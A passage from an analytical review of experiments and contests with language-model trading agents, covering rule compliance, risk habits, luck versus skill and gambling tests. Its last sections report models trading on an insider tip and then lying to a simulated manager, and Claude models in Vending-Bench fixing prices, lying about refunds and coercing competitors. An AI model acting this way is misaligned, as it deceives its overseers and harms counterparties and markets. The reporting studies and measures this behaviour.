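The 97.5% is a share of the money lost, measured in percentage points per trade, not a share of trades. If a position with a 1% stop-loss loses 1.2%, the audit counts 1 point as inside the limit and 0.2 points as outside. Depending on the agent, between 1.7% and 12.5% of losing trades overshot the stop-loss by more than a small allowance. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount.

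The stable stop-losses look more like the models' own discipline, because the models chose the distances. But the prompt had already configured a stop-loss, and the distances hardly varied. If the models mostly copied the configured value, they were following an instruction, and there is no sign that they would otherwise have departed from it. Keeping the distance stable is also not always prudent, because ordinary price swings are more likely to trigger a 1% stop-loss in a volatile market. Barton and colleagues treated a similar lack of adjustment in the leverage of DXAP's agents as a weakness.

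The test for trading more after losses compares the share of trades that followed a loss with the agent's overall share of losing trades. If an agent holds one position at a time, these figures will be nearly equal however it reacts to losses, because exactly one new trade follows each finished trade. An agent that waited a day after every win and a minute after every loss would still pass. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the test could have detected some changes in trading after losses, but the time between trades would have been a better measure.

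The one run that broke the five-position limit reached seven open positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March. Naja and colleagues call the limit "enforced rather than intended", but they don't explain how the agent exceeded it. Either the software failed to block the extra positions or it was not set up to block them. We don't know whether any model in the other 23 runs tried to open a sixth position. Separate records of decisions, risk reports and orders, like those kept by the test system in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), would show this.

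The audit describes this as the only breach of an agent's mandate that its tests found. But the log also contains 165 positions (6% of the total) in XRP and Litecoin, which were not on the agents' declared list of assets. The list may have been out of date, but if it was correct, the agents traded outside it far more often than they broke the position limit.

### The August outage

From 13 to 25 August, Hygentra's engine could not execute its agents' stop-losses or profit targets because of an intentional configuration change during an infrastructure migration. The agents' plans stayed on record, but routine jobs that reconcile Hygentra's records with the exchange, rather than the engine, closed 30 positions. Bitcoin twice rose by more than 7% in a day during this period.

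The outage doesn't show that the models would have ignored their stop-losses, because Naja and colleagues don't say whether the models knew about the change or could close positions themselves. If Hygentra had told the models about the change and let them send closing orders, those 13 days would have been a good test of whether they kept to their plans without the engine.

The 30 trades affected by the outage happened to be profitable overall. Without them, the breakout agent's summed returns fall from +9.9 percentage points to −4.7, and the trend-following agent's from +37.0 to +29.6. When the engine came back, it recorded overdue stop-losses at their declared levels. If the market had already moved past those levels, the 97.5% figure overstates how well the losses were contained.

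Following the rules closely did not guarantee a profit in normal months either. The momentum agent kept 95.7% of its gross loss within its stop-losses and still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Perfect stop-losses would have reduced that average loss only to 0.023%.

Many academic trading systems lack an engine of this kind. In their review, Wang and Saxena found six systems that addressed loss limits in some form, but none that enforced them with fixed software rules.

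### Rule scores in LiveMACE

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured rule-following separately from profit. Five models paper-traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each account started with $10,000, and the models made decisions every four hours.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained a ranked rulebook. Its hard rules included limiting leverage to 5x, putting no more than 15% of the account in any one asset, and keeping at least 10% in cash. Its six softer preferences included keeping cash below 15% and not holding for two or more decisions in a row.

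A program checked the models' decisions and produced two figures. The hard-rule pass rate is the share of decision rounds in which a model met every hard rule that applied. The soft score is the average share of the six preferences that its trades satisfied, leaving out rounds without trades. The overall score is the product of the two:

rule satisfaction = hard-rule pass rate × soft score

DeepSeek, for example, had a pass rate of 0.877 and a soft score of about 0.966, which multiply to 0.847. Another language model graded the agents' written explanations on whether they identified the right rules and correctly resolved conflicts between them. The last column of the table shows this grade.

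| Model | Return | Largest drawdown | Hard-rule pass rate | Rule satisfaction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.5% | 4.9% | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.8% | 4.3% | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok 4.20 | +3.1% | 5.2% | 0.834 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.7% | 5.2% | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3 Max | +4.4% | 5.7% | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.511 |

Rule satisfaction had almost no correlation with returns (rank correlation −0.1). GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek earned almost the same return, although GPT-5.4 broke a hard rule in nearly a third of its rounds and DeepSeek in about an eighth.

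The scores match the drawdowns much better. Models with higher rule satisfaction generally had smaller drawdowns (rank correlation 0.9). But with only five models, a match this close would occur by chance about one time in 24, and the drawdowns differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

Models could follow this rulebook without being cautious. The same five models' largest drawdowns averaged 5.0% under the rules and 2.7% when they traded without them. Zhao and colleagues may have measured the two sets of drawdowns over different intervals, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Average returns were also higher under the rules, at 4.5% compared with 2.3%. The rulebook discouraged idle cash and inactivity, and its prompt included the instruction to "Seek alpha aggressively within your compliance boundaries" (alpha is profit beyond what the market provides). The ordinary prompt included an instruction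 to keep drawdowns below 5%. More exposure helped in a month when buying and holding made money.

### How the models broke the rules

Most breaches of the 15% limit look like mistakes rather than deliberate choices. GPT-5.4 broke the limit 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen 36 times. On 5 May, GPT-5.4 reasoned that it had 13.66% of its account in the cryptocurrency Solana and that buying another $600 would keep it below 15%. But $600 was about 6% of the account, so the purchase would take the total to 19.44%. Two hours later it ordered another $900, for a total of 28.04%.

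Qwen treated the 15% limit as a target, as some of DXRG's agents had done with a 33% limit. It bought exactly $1,500 of ether with its $10,000 account, and a price rise then pushed the position above the limit. The rulebook may have encouraged this, because one of its preferences was to keep 30% to 70% of holdings in platforms such as ether and Solana. Under the limit, those two could make up at most 30% of the account, so a model that relied on them to meet this preference had to keep both fairly close to 15%.

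The pass rate also counts a breach as a failure even if the model repairs it. On 1 May, DeepSeek's cash had slipped to 9.92% of its account, just below the minimum. To fix this, it sold $60 of ether, which brought cash back to 10.51%. The program still marked the round as a failure because the account was in breach when the round began. But the software automatically rejected orders above the leverage limit, so part of the pass rate reflects that enforcement.

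The preference against repeated holding resembles the cap that Gemini 2.5 Flash got around, but Flash's cap was fixed and had no exception for quiet markets. Under the preference, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 could keep holding openly, because the rule allowed that exception and the only penalty was a lower score. Grok 4.20 fell short of the preference 64 times per 100 decisions and GPT-5.4 46 times. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show that the softer rule prevented evasion, but it does show how a rule's design affects what counts as breaking it.

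Written explanations were an unreliable sign of compliance. On 2 May, DeepSeek received full marks for its trades without mentioning any rules. On 19 April, it wrote an orderly explanation of how it had repaired two breaches of the 15% limit and cited the correct rule numbers, but the program found that neither breach existed. DeepSeek had misread its portfolio and, as a result, sold about $159 of ether and Solana in the simulated account.

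## Separating skill and stable risk habits from luck

A model can make money by luck, and one with steady trading habits can still lose money. Skill and stable risk habits are therefore separate questions. Habits should be easier to detect than skill, because each account has only one final return but hundreds or thousands of decisions.

### A comparison with random trading

By 27 October 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money in Alpha Arena. To find out how unusual this was, Magnus Ross's *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated traders that bet at random on the same six coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of these random traders did at least as well as the leading model.

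One in ten may sound impressive, but Alpha Arena had six entrants, and the leader was simply whichever had done best. If six independent traders each have a 10% chance of reaching that gain, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

The six models' results were not independent, since they traded the same coins and at times all bet on rising prices. This makes the chance of at least one model succeeding by luck somewhat lower than 47%, but raises the chance of several succeeding together, as DeepSeek and Qwen did. Measuring gains on 27 October, when the accounts peaked, also makes the models look better, because more than 10% of random traders would have reached such a gain at some point during the 17 days.

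By the end of the season, Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading. But 17 days is too short to rule out skill. A rough test is to multiply the daily Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of days, with a result of about 2 or more counting as statistically significant. To reach that in 17 days, a trader would need a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.49. A trader with a ratio of 0.05 would need 1,600 days, more than four years.

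### Skill or market exposure

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed past markets to make up for the shortage of data. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each simulated account started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten stocks, without borrowing or short-selling. The models made decisions after every fifth trading day and received only news published by then. In "blind" runs, code names replaced the companies' names to reduce the chance that the models would recall what had happened.

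Wang split each account's daily return above the safe rate into parts:

return = alpha + market exposure + size exposure + growth exposure + momentum exposure + unexplained remainder

The exposures are what the account would have earned by holding broad groups of stocks, such as the whole market, small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha is the average return left over, which could come from skill at picking stocks. If the market added 5% to an account, a lean towards growth stocks added 1%, and alpha was −2%, the total would be eight points, ignoring the minus sign. Exposures would make up six of those points, or 75%. In Wang's median run, exposures made up 78%.

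None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence against skill because a run typically needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all the runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the runs probably showed little or no skill on average.

Wang also tested the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by replacing each stock 1,000 times with a random one from the same sector. The models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. The stocks they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every model in both 2026 and 2020.

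In 2022, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 1.4% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. It seems to have avoided the fall by keeping nearly all its money out of stocks. Its market exposure was only 0.01, where 1 means moving one-for-one with the market, and its alpha was zero, so beating the fund is not good evidence of skill.

Records from live services also show little sign of skill. Barton and colleagues compared how DXAP's agents ranked in one period and the next and found a rank correlation of 0.018, so past success was almost useless for predicting future success.

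In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) argue that models are not just guessing. They gave each of 21 models two simulated portfolios, one of US stocks and one of Polymarket contracts, for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. They then calculated what each portfolio would have earned if the model's decisions had taken effect several days late. Delays reduced returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns in stocks. The Polymarket result suggests that the models responded to current information, but 17 of the 21 still lost money there.

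### How far repeated runs diverge

Wang ran some models several times over the same period. Two runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that controls random choices in the software, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

The seed also set the code names in blind runs, so those runs were not quite identical. Even with the same seed, 24 reruns ended an average of 5.4 points from the originals, although Wang had made small changes to the code in between.

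If returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs of the same model implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best and worst of six such runs would then typically differ by nearly 12 points, more than the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst of the six different models. Part of that 8.7-point gap may still reflect real differences between the models, because some of their averages cover several runs and should vary less than single runs do. Alpha Arena's first season had only one account per model, and its leverage of up to 20x would have magnified small differences between runs.

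In live trading, even a short delay can change the result. Barton and colleagues compared identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $9 and the other lost $75.

### Market exposure as a habit

Wang's data give better evidence of stable habits than of skill. The table shows each model's average market exposure and alpha in its blind runs for the 2026, 2022 and 2020 periods, in that order.

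| Model | Runs per period | Market exposure | Alpha, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 0.70 / 0.46 / 0.47 | −1.6 / −8.9 / −9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.50 | −1.2 / −1.0 / −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0.59 / 0.55 / 0.34 | +1.8 / −0.5 / +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.30 | +3.5 / −3.0 / −8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 0.23 / 0.01 / 0.23 | −3.2 / 0.0 / −2.6 |
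| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.19 / 0.25 / 0.19 | −8.7 / +2.7 / +7.7 |

The same three models had the highest exposure in all three periods. If exposure were random, this would happen about one time in 400. The standard prompt did not ask for any particular trading style, so the differences in exposure probably come from the models. By contrast, alpha changed sign between periods for half the models.

A model can have low exposure for reasons other than caution. Llama usually bought one stock and held it, which might reflect the limits of a very small model. The two Claude Haiku models differed widely, so one model's habits may not carry over to another from the same company.

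The models' risk-taking also changed with the information and instructions they received. When they saw the companies' real names, their market exposure rose in 38 of 43 comparisons, by 0.21 on average. In a separate test, Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt asking for at least 30% cash in uncertain or threatening markets. The share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. A model may therefore have a stable default level of risk that a single instruction can override.

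The models shared a costly tendency to sell stocks too late to avoid much of the loss and buy back too slowly to benefit from much of the recovery. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

### Repeating the same decision

Giving a model the same situation several times tests a habit more directly. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations from DXAP to three models (Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7). On average, each model's decisions fell about 2.6% short of the best achievable result, and the differences were far too small to tell the models apart.

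Another part of the test required each model to trade in 280 cases, each presented three times. Claude changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models in about 90% to 95%. If all the cases were alike, Claude would have made its most common choice about 87% of the time and the Qwen models roughly 37% to 46%.

Claude was the most consistent of the three models, but all three models' picks ranked about as well as random ones. Inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault here, because the strategies were worded loosely enough that several trades could satisfy them. The test measured only what the models traded, so it provides little evidence about whether their risk-taking was repeatable. For example, a model could pick a different coin every time but always use 5x leverage.

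In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models trade bitcoin on daily data from 2025, running each model five times with identical settings. The runs diverged even with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero. On average, two runs of GPT-5.2 made the same decision on 88% of days, compared with 76% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Part of this gap in consistency arises because GPT-5.2 held more often than Grok. GPT-5.2 held on at least 80% of days. Two unrelated series of decisions with 80% holding, 10% buying and 10% selling would agree on 66% of days by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Grok held on nearly 60% of days, and the same calculation with 60% holding, 20% buying and 20% selling gives 44%. Grok was almost as consistent as GPT-5.2 once chance agreement is taken into account.

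The same models then wrote trading programs instead of choosing each trade. The programs' risk profiles were stable across repeated runs. Gemini 3 Pro's programs had the largest drawdowns, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok were among the most cautious. Yet Grok had been the most active of the six when it chose trades itself. Activity and drawdown measure different things, but calling Grok "aggressive" after the first task would have wrongly suggested that its programs would be risky too.

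Even a repeatable pattern may not reflect an attitude to risk. Ross suggests that the trading styles in Alpha Arena could come from "token bias", a tendency to favour certain words or word fragments over others. A model that favours the word "buy" would look optimistic whatever the market was doing. An experimenter could test this by replacing "buy" and "sell" with neutral labels and changing which label stands for which action. If the model kept buying, its preference would be for the trade rather than the word.

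### Models across harnesses and markets

Qian and colleagues concluded from their contest, Agent Market Arena, that the harness mattered more than the model. LiveTradeBench used one harness for all its models, so it could not test that conclusion, but it found clear differences between the models. Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20% of its stock portfolio in cash, while GPT-5 almost always kept less than 10%. GPT-4o concentrated on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while GPT-5 spread its money more widely.

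Agent Market Arena is also a limited test of risk appetite, because its agents could buy, sell or hold but did not choose a position size. Its results still suggest that risk can depend on the combination of model and harness. When trading Tesla shares, GPT-4.1 had the least volatile returns of the five models in one harness (34% annualized volatility) and the most volatile in another (51%).

Qian and colleagues report only one run of each combination, so luck could explain that reversal. The runs may also have covered different days. In one harness, GPT-4o's total return on Tesla was −4.25%, which they annualize to −54.22%. Their formula gives that result only if the run lasted about 14 trading days. The same calculation gives about 43 for GPT-4.1 in that harness.

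The volatility figures from Yu and colleagues do not support their claim that the models' styles carried over from stocks to Polymarket. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between volatility in the two markets is 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest volatility in stocks and the second-highest on Polymarket.

The models' stock portfolios had similar volatility, between 9% and 13% a year, probably because every model chose from the same 15 large companies. Yu and colleagues call GPT-5 risk-seeking and Grok 4 conservative, but the two models had almost the same volatility in stocks (10.6% and 10.4%). On Polymarket, GPT-5's volatility was 130% and Grok 4's was 47%. A difference in risk appetite may show up only where the available bets allow it. Cash holdings could be a better measure of habit than volatility, since the model chooses them directly.

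### Activity across contests

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) also reports distinct trading styles in the University of Hong Kong's currency contest. If a style belonged to a model, or to a company's models, it should reappear in other contests. The table compares how often models from three companies traded. "Most" and "fewest" refer to all the models in that contest, and a dash means no count is available or the company had no entrant.

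| Contest | Length | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | Sonnet 4.5: 38 | 2.5 Pro: 238 | – |
| Kalshi | 57 days | Opus 4.5: 886 (most) | 3 Pro: 664 | 4.1 Fast: 129 (fewest) |
| Polymarket | 28 days | Opus 4.5: 86 | 3 Pro: 155 (most) | 4.1 Fast: 0 (fewest) |
| Kalshi, simulated money | 3 days | Opus 4.6: 46 (most) | 3.1 Pro: 0 (fewest) | – |
| Polymarket, simulated money | 3 days | Opus 4.6: 59 | 3.1 Pro: 76 (most) | – |
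| Hong Kong currency contest | 6 weeks | Opus 4.6: over 1,000 | 3.1 Pro: over 1,000 | 4.1 Fast: about 200 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest trades of the three Alpha Arena models with published counts. It may not have traded least overall, because Nof1 found that Grok 4 was usually the least active in its trial runs. Claude Opus 4.5 traded more than any other model on Kalshi, but the two versions of Claude had different markets, prompts and tools. Their trade counts may also not be directly comparable, because models in Alpha Arena could not add to an open position, while those on Kalshi could buy more of the same contract.

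Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket during the same three days, a difference that changes in version cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues, who ran both contests, suggest that the model did better when it could search for its own markets. It may have found nothing worth buying on Kalshi's fixed list, or had trouble placing orders there. Someone who watched only one exchange would have misjudged how active the model was.

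Grok 4.1 Fast has the most consistent record in the table. It traded little on Kalshi, not at all on Polymarket and relatively rarely in Hong Kong. But in the bitcoin test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, it was more active than the other five models. That test required a daily decision to buy, hold or sell a single asset and had no trading costs, which may have encouraged it to trade.

### What repeated, crossed runs would establish

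A crossed experiment would run every model in every harness and every market period, and repeat each combination several times. Four models, three harnesses, three periods and five repeats would take 180 runs, about twice as many as Wang's 91. For a measure such as leverage or the share of money in cash, the researchers could then estimate each part of this sum:

measured risk = average + effect of the model + effect of the harness + effect of their combination + variation between runs

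The market period would add similar terms. If Claude kept more cash than Gemini in every harness and period, and the gap was larger than the differences between repeated runs of one model, it would very likely come from the models. If Gemini kept more cash than Claude in one harness, and did so each time the test was repeated, the habit would depend on the combination of model and harness.

Skill would take more runs to establish than risk habits. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is 4.6 points, researchers would need about 37 runs of each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in average return. A large change in behaviour would take far fewer runs to detect. For example, Wang's cash rule lowered the share in stocks in all six comparisons.

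Repeating runs in the same period averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not market luck. A hundred runs of a model that tends to bet on rising prices would all look good in a rally. To test for skill, researchers need many separate periods, including some that favour the opposite bet.

Researchers would also need to reword the instructions without changing their meaning, since Nof1 found that trivial changes to a prompt could alter the trading. Otherwise, they could mistake a model's reaction to one phrase for a stable risk habit.

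## Laboratory experiments on risk-taking and rule-breaking with simulated money

Researchers using simulated money can set the odds, so they know beforehand which bet is best, something nobody knows in a live market. They can also simulate insider trading without harming anyone by giving a model an invented tip, whereas a contest organiser can't lawfully give it a real one. And they can repeat the same situation hundreds of times while changing a single instruction.

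The experimenter can also control how much money a model has, whereas the balances in Alpha Arena diverged within days. The poker experiment in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one model 1,000, 500 or 100 chips while the rest of the table stays the same. In other rounds it raises the compulsory bets for everyone, which makes each hand more expensive without disadvantaging any one player.

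### Gambling with fixed and chosen bets

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10% of what it bet. It could stop at any point, and its best choice was not to bet at all. The researchers compare the models' betting with behaviour that clinicians look for in problem gamblers, such as chasing losses. Despite the title, they don't claim that models feel cravings.

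In half of the games, every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet, up to $100. A second game, described below, tested the effect of asking a model to set its own target. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, chosen bets | Second game, no target | Second game, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
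| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Arithmetic alone explains some of the slot-machine difference. A model that bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, whereas one that bets $100 needs only one. In most games the models also couldn't work out that the machine was unfavourable, because only eight of the 32 prompts gave both the chance of winning and the size of the payout.

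A control experiment addressed both problems. Three of the commercial models played with the odds in the prompt, under two conditions with the same maximum bet. In one, they had to bet the maximum every time, and in the other, they could bet any amount up to it. The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, by 7 to 45 percentage points, at every maximum tested.

The models went bankrupt because they kept playing a game that lost money on average. With a $70 maximum bet, GPT-4o-mini bet only about $15 to $20 at a time but continued for 17 to 20 rounds.

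Lee and colleagues then relaxed Llama's betting rules one step at a time. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games with a compulsory $70 bet, 5% when it could choose its bet once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. Raising the maximum bet to the whole balance left the rate about the same, at 80%. They conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new bet after a loss.

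This is probably only part of the explanation. In a repeat of the comparison, Llama placed no bet in 44 of 100 games with a fixed stake, so a large fixed stake also discouraged it from starting. The evidence of loss-chasing is also weaker than it looks. After a loss, models that chose their own bets increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%. But a model that loses $50 of its $100 and bets $50 again has doubled that share without raising its bet.

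In the second game, each round offered a safe exit and three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the least risky gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake. Both lost 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the riskier one added risk without raising the expected return.

When the models were told to set their own target, bankruptcies rose from about 19% to 36%, and the models chose the riskiest gamble more often. Telling them to maximise the reward had no such effect. The models raised their targets during play in almost half of the games, so the targets didn't work as stopping points.

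The increase came almost entirely from the four commercial models. For Llama and Gemma together it was two percentage points, which could be due to chance. All six models are small or old compared with those in the 2026 contests. The slot-machine prompt also told them that they were playing at a casino, so a model might keep betting because it assumes that it is meant to play and that nothing is at stake. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value reduced the gap between chosen and fixed bets in every model that showed a gap, much as one sentence about cash changed GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio in Wang's experiment.

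Lee and colleagues also changed how much Llama and Gemma bet by altering the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity and calculated the average difference between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the activity made the models bet a larger share of their balance. Removing it lowered the share by about four percentage points in Gemma and five in Llama.

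Newer models can calculate a sensible bet and still fail to place it. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models bet simulated money on football matches, nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, in its reasoning, but many then used round numbers or a flat stake. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the formula but never used it because of formatting errors. It ended by accidentally betting 98% of its money on Burnley against Luton, which would have looked like reckless gambling to anyone who saw only that bet.

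### Trading plans after risk reports and before losses

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, by Weicheng Xue, describes the TradeArena experiments, which tested whether newer models become more careful when told they have taken too much risk. Five models managed simulated portfolios of the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether through 52 weekly decisions. Software cut back or blocked any decision that exceeded its risk limits.

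Each model traded under three conditions. In one, its prompts included true reports of what the software had cut or blocked. In another, the reports had the same layout but made-up figures. In the third, the prompts included no reports. The table shows the exposure each model proposed late in the run, where 1 means positions worth as much as the whole account.

| Model | Exposure, true reports | Exposure, made-up reports | Exposure, no reports | Return, true reports | Return, no reports |
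|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.01 | −30.8% | −24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −23.2% | −31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.17 | −16.9% | −26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | −30.6% | −29.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.02 | −12.5% | −30.6% |

Four of the five models proposed less exposure with true reports than with none, including Gemini, which proposed about 40% less. Three models also proposed less exposure with made-up reports, so part of the effect may come from seeing any warning at all. Each combination was run only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

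Xue also found that each of the five models proposed less exposure, on average, in the week after the software had cut or blocked a decision. This is weaker evidence of learning, because the software intervenes when a proposal is unusually large, and the next one would tend to be smaller anyway. Proposed exposure also fell during every run, including those without reports.

Lower exposure didn't reliably improve returns. With true reports, Gemini cut its exposure the most but had lower returns than without them, while Kimi didn't cut its exposure and had much higher returns. A model that responds to every warning is also easy to mislead. False reports of severe violations, which Xue inserted into runs that were going well, could make the models too cautious.

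In a separate test with 51 US shares, GPT-5.5 proposed positions worth 160% of the account in Alphabet's two classes of shares, which rise and fall almost identically. It assessed each class separately as a promising share with good momentum. The software approved 9.5%. Grok 4.20's related bets in Prediction Arena had the same weakness.

Xue also looked for warning signs in the models' written plans. Software converted each plan into numbers that represent its content, and Xue compared the plans from the four decisions before the bottom of a drawdown with those from ordinary weeks. The plans before the bottom differed from the ordinary ones and varied less. When three of the models gave only their target positions, without explanation, the positions still contained warning signs.

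The plans may have changed in response to losses rather than giving early warning of them, because an account is usually already losing money in the four weeks before its lowest point. A useful signal would have to appear before the account starts to fall.

### An insider tip and a report to the manager

None of these experiments offered the models a profitable act that they knew to be forbidden. A well-known 2023 test by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn did. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated firm's portfolio, gave it an insider tip about a coming merger, and then asked it to explain its trade to a manager. They found that a model under pressure could use such a tip and conceal it.

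Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the test with seven freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In their version, the public advice is to hold, and the prompt contains no instruction to use or hide the tip. After the model reports on its trade, the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

The standing instructions were ethical, neutral, profit-maximising or ruthless. Onyame and colleagues combined each with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the organisation's existence or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each model 100 times in each combination, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. They also tested teams of three agents built on the same model.

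| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report, among those that traded on it | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, among those that concealed it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Almost two-thirds of the single agents did not trade on the tip, but those that did nearly always lied about it. Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did because they made the forbidden trade more often.

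The teams' higher rate may be partly due to their job descriptions. One agent's job was to gather and pass on relevant "public and private" market signals, which could make the tip look like a normal part of the work. To measure the effect of teamwork alone, the researchers would have to give a single agent the same description.

With ruthless instructions, 60% of single agents traded on the tip and kept up the deception, about twice the average for all instructions. Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. When the organisation's existence was at stake, about 9% of single agents with ethical instructions carried out the whole deception, compared with 80% of teams.

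In one run, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used insider information and that the simplest course was to "deny prior knowledge". It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity and that the timing was fortunate. This is clearer evidence of deception than Gemini 2.5 Flash's neutral one-line explanation in Nof1's trials, because Llama's reply was false regardless of its private reasoning.

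The test has been public since 2023, so these models' training data may include descriptions of it. Onyame and colleagues measured trading, concealment and persistence, but not whether the models suspected they were being tested. Another language model graded the runs and may have made mistakes. None of the commercial models in the trading contests took part, so the results can't be applied directly to them.

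The study also shows that training can change this conduct with little effect on general ability. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, then had a smaller, honesty-trained model correct their answers word by word. The share of single agents that traded on the tip and kept lying about it fell from 31% to 6%, and the share of teams fell from 62% to 15%. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, no model lost more than 3.2 percentage points.

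### Price-fixing in a simulated vending business

The most detailed reports of newer commercial models misbehaving for profit come from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. In its Vending-Bench 2 benchmark, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

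Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the instruction is to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location. An online profile, *Andon Labs*, quotes a prompt saying that only the most profitable agents may continue after a year and that the others "will be shut down".

Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. In Arena, Claude formed a price-fixing cartel with its competitors. Two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. Between them, the three models also lied about refunds and used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's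 prices.

Their successor Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did none of the rest, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It also made less money than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that it reasoned at such length that it filled its memory and had to condense it more often, losing information each time. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, so the lower earnings don't show that honesty reduced its profit.

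Claude Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which the model competed with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made every proposal to fix prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a larger set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.

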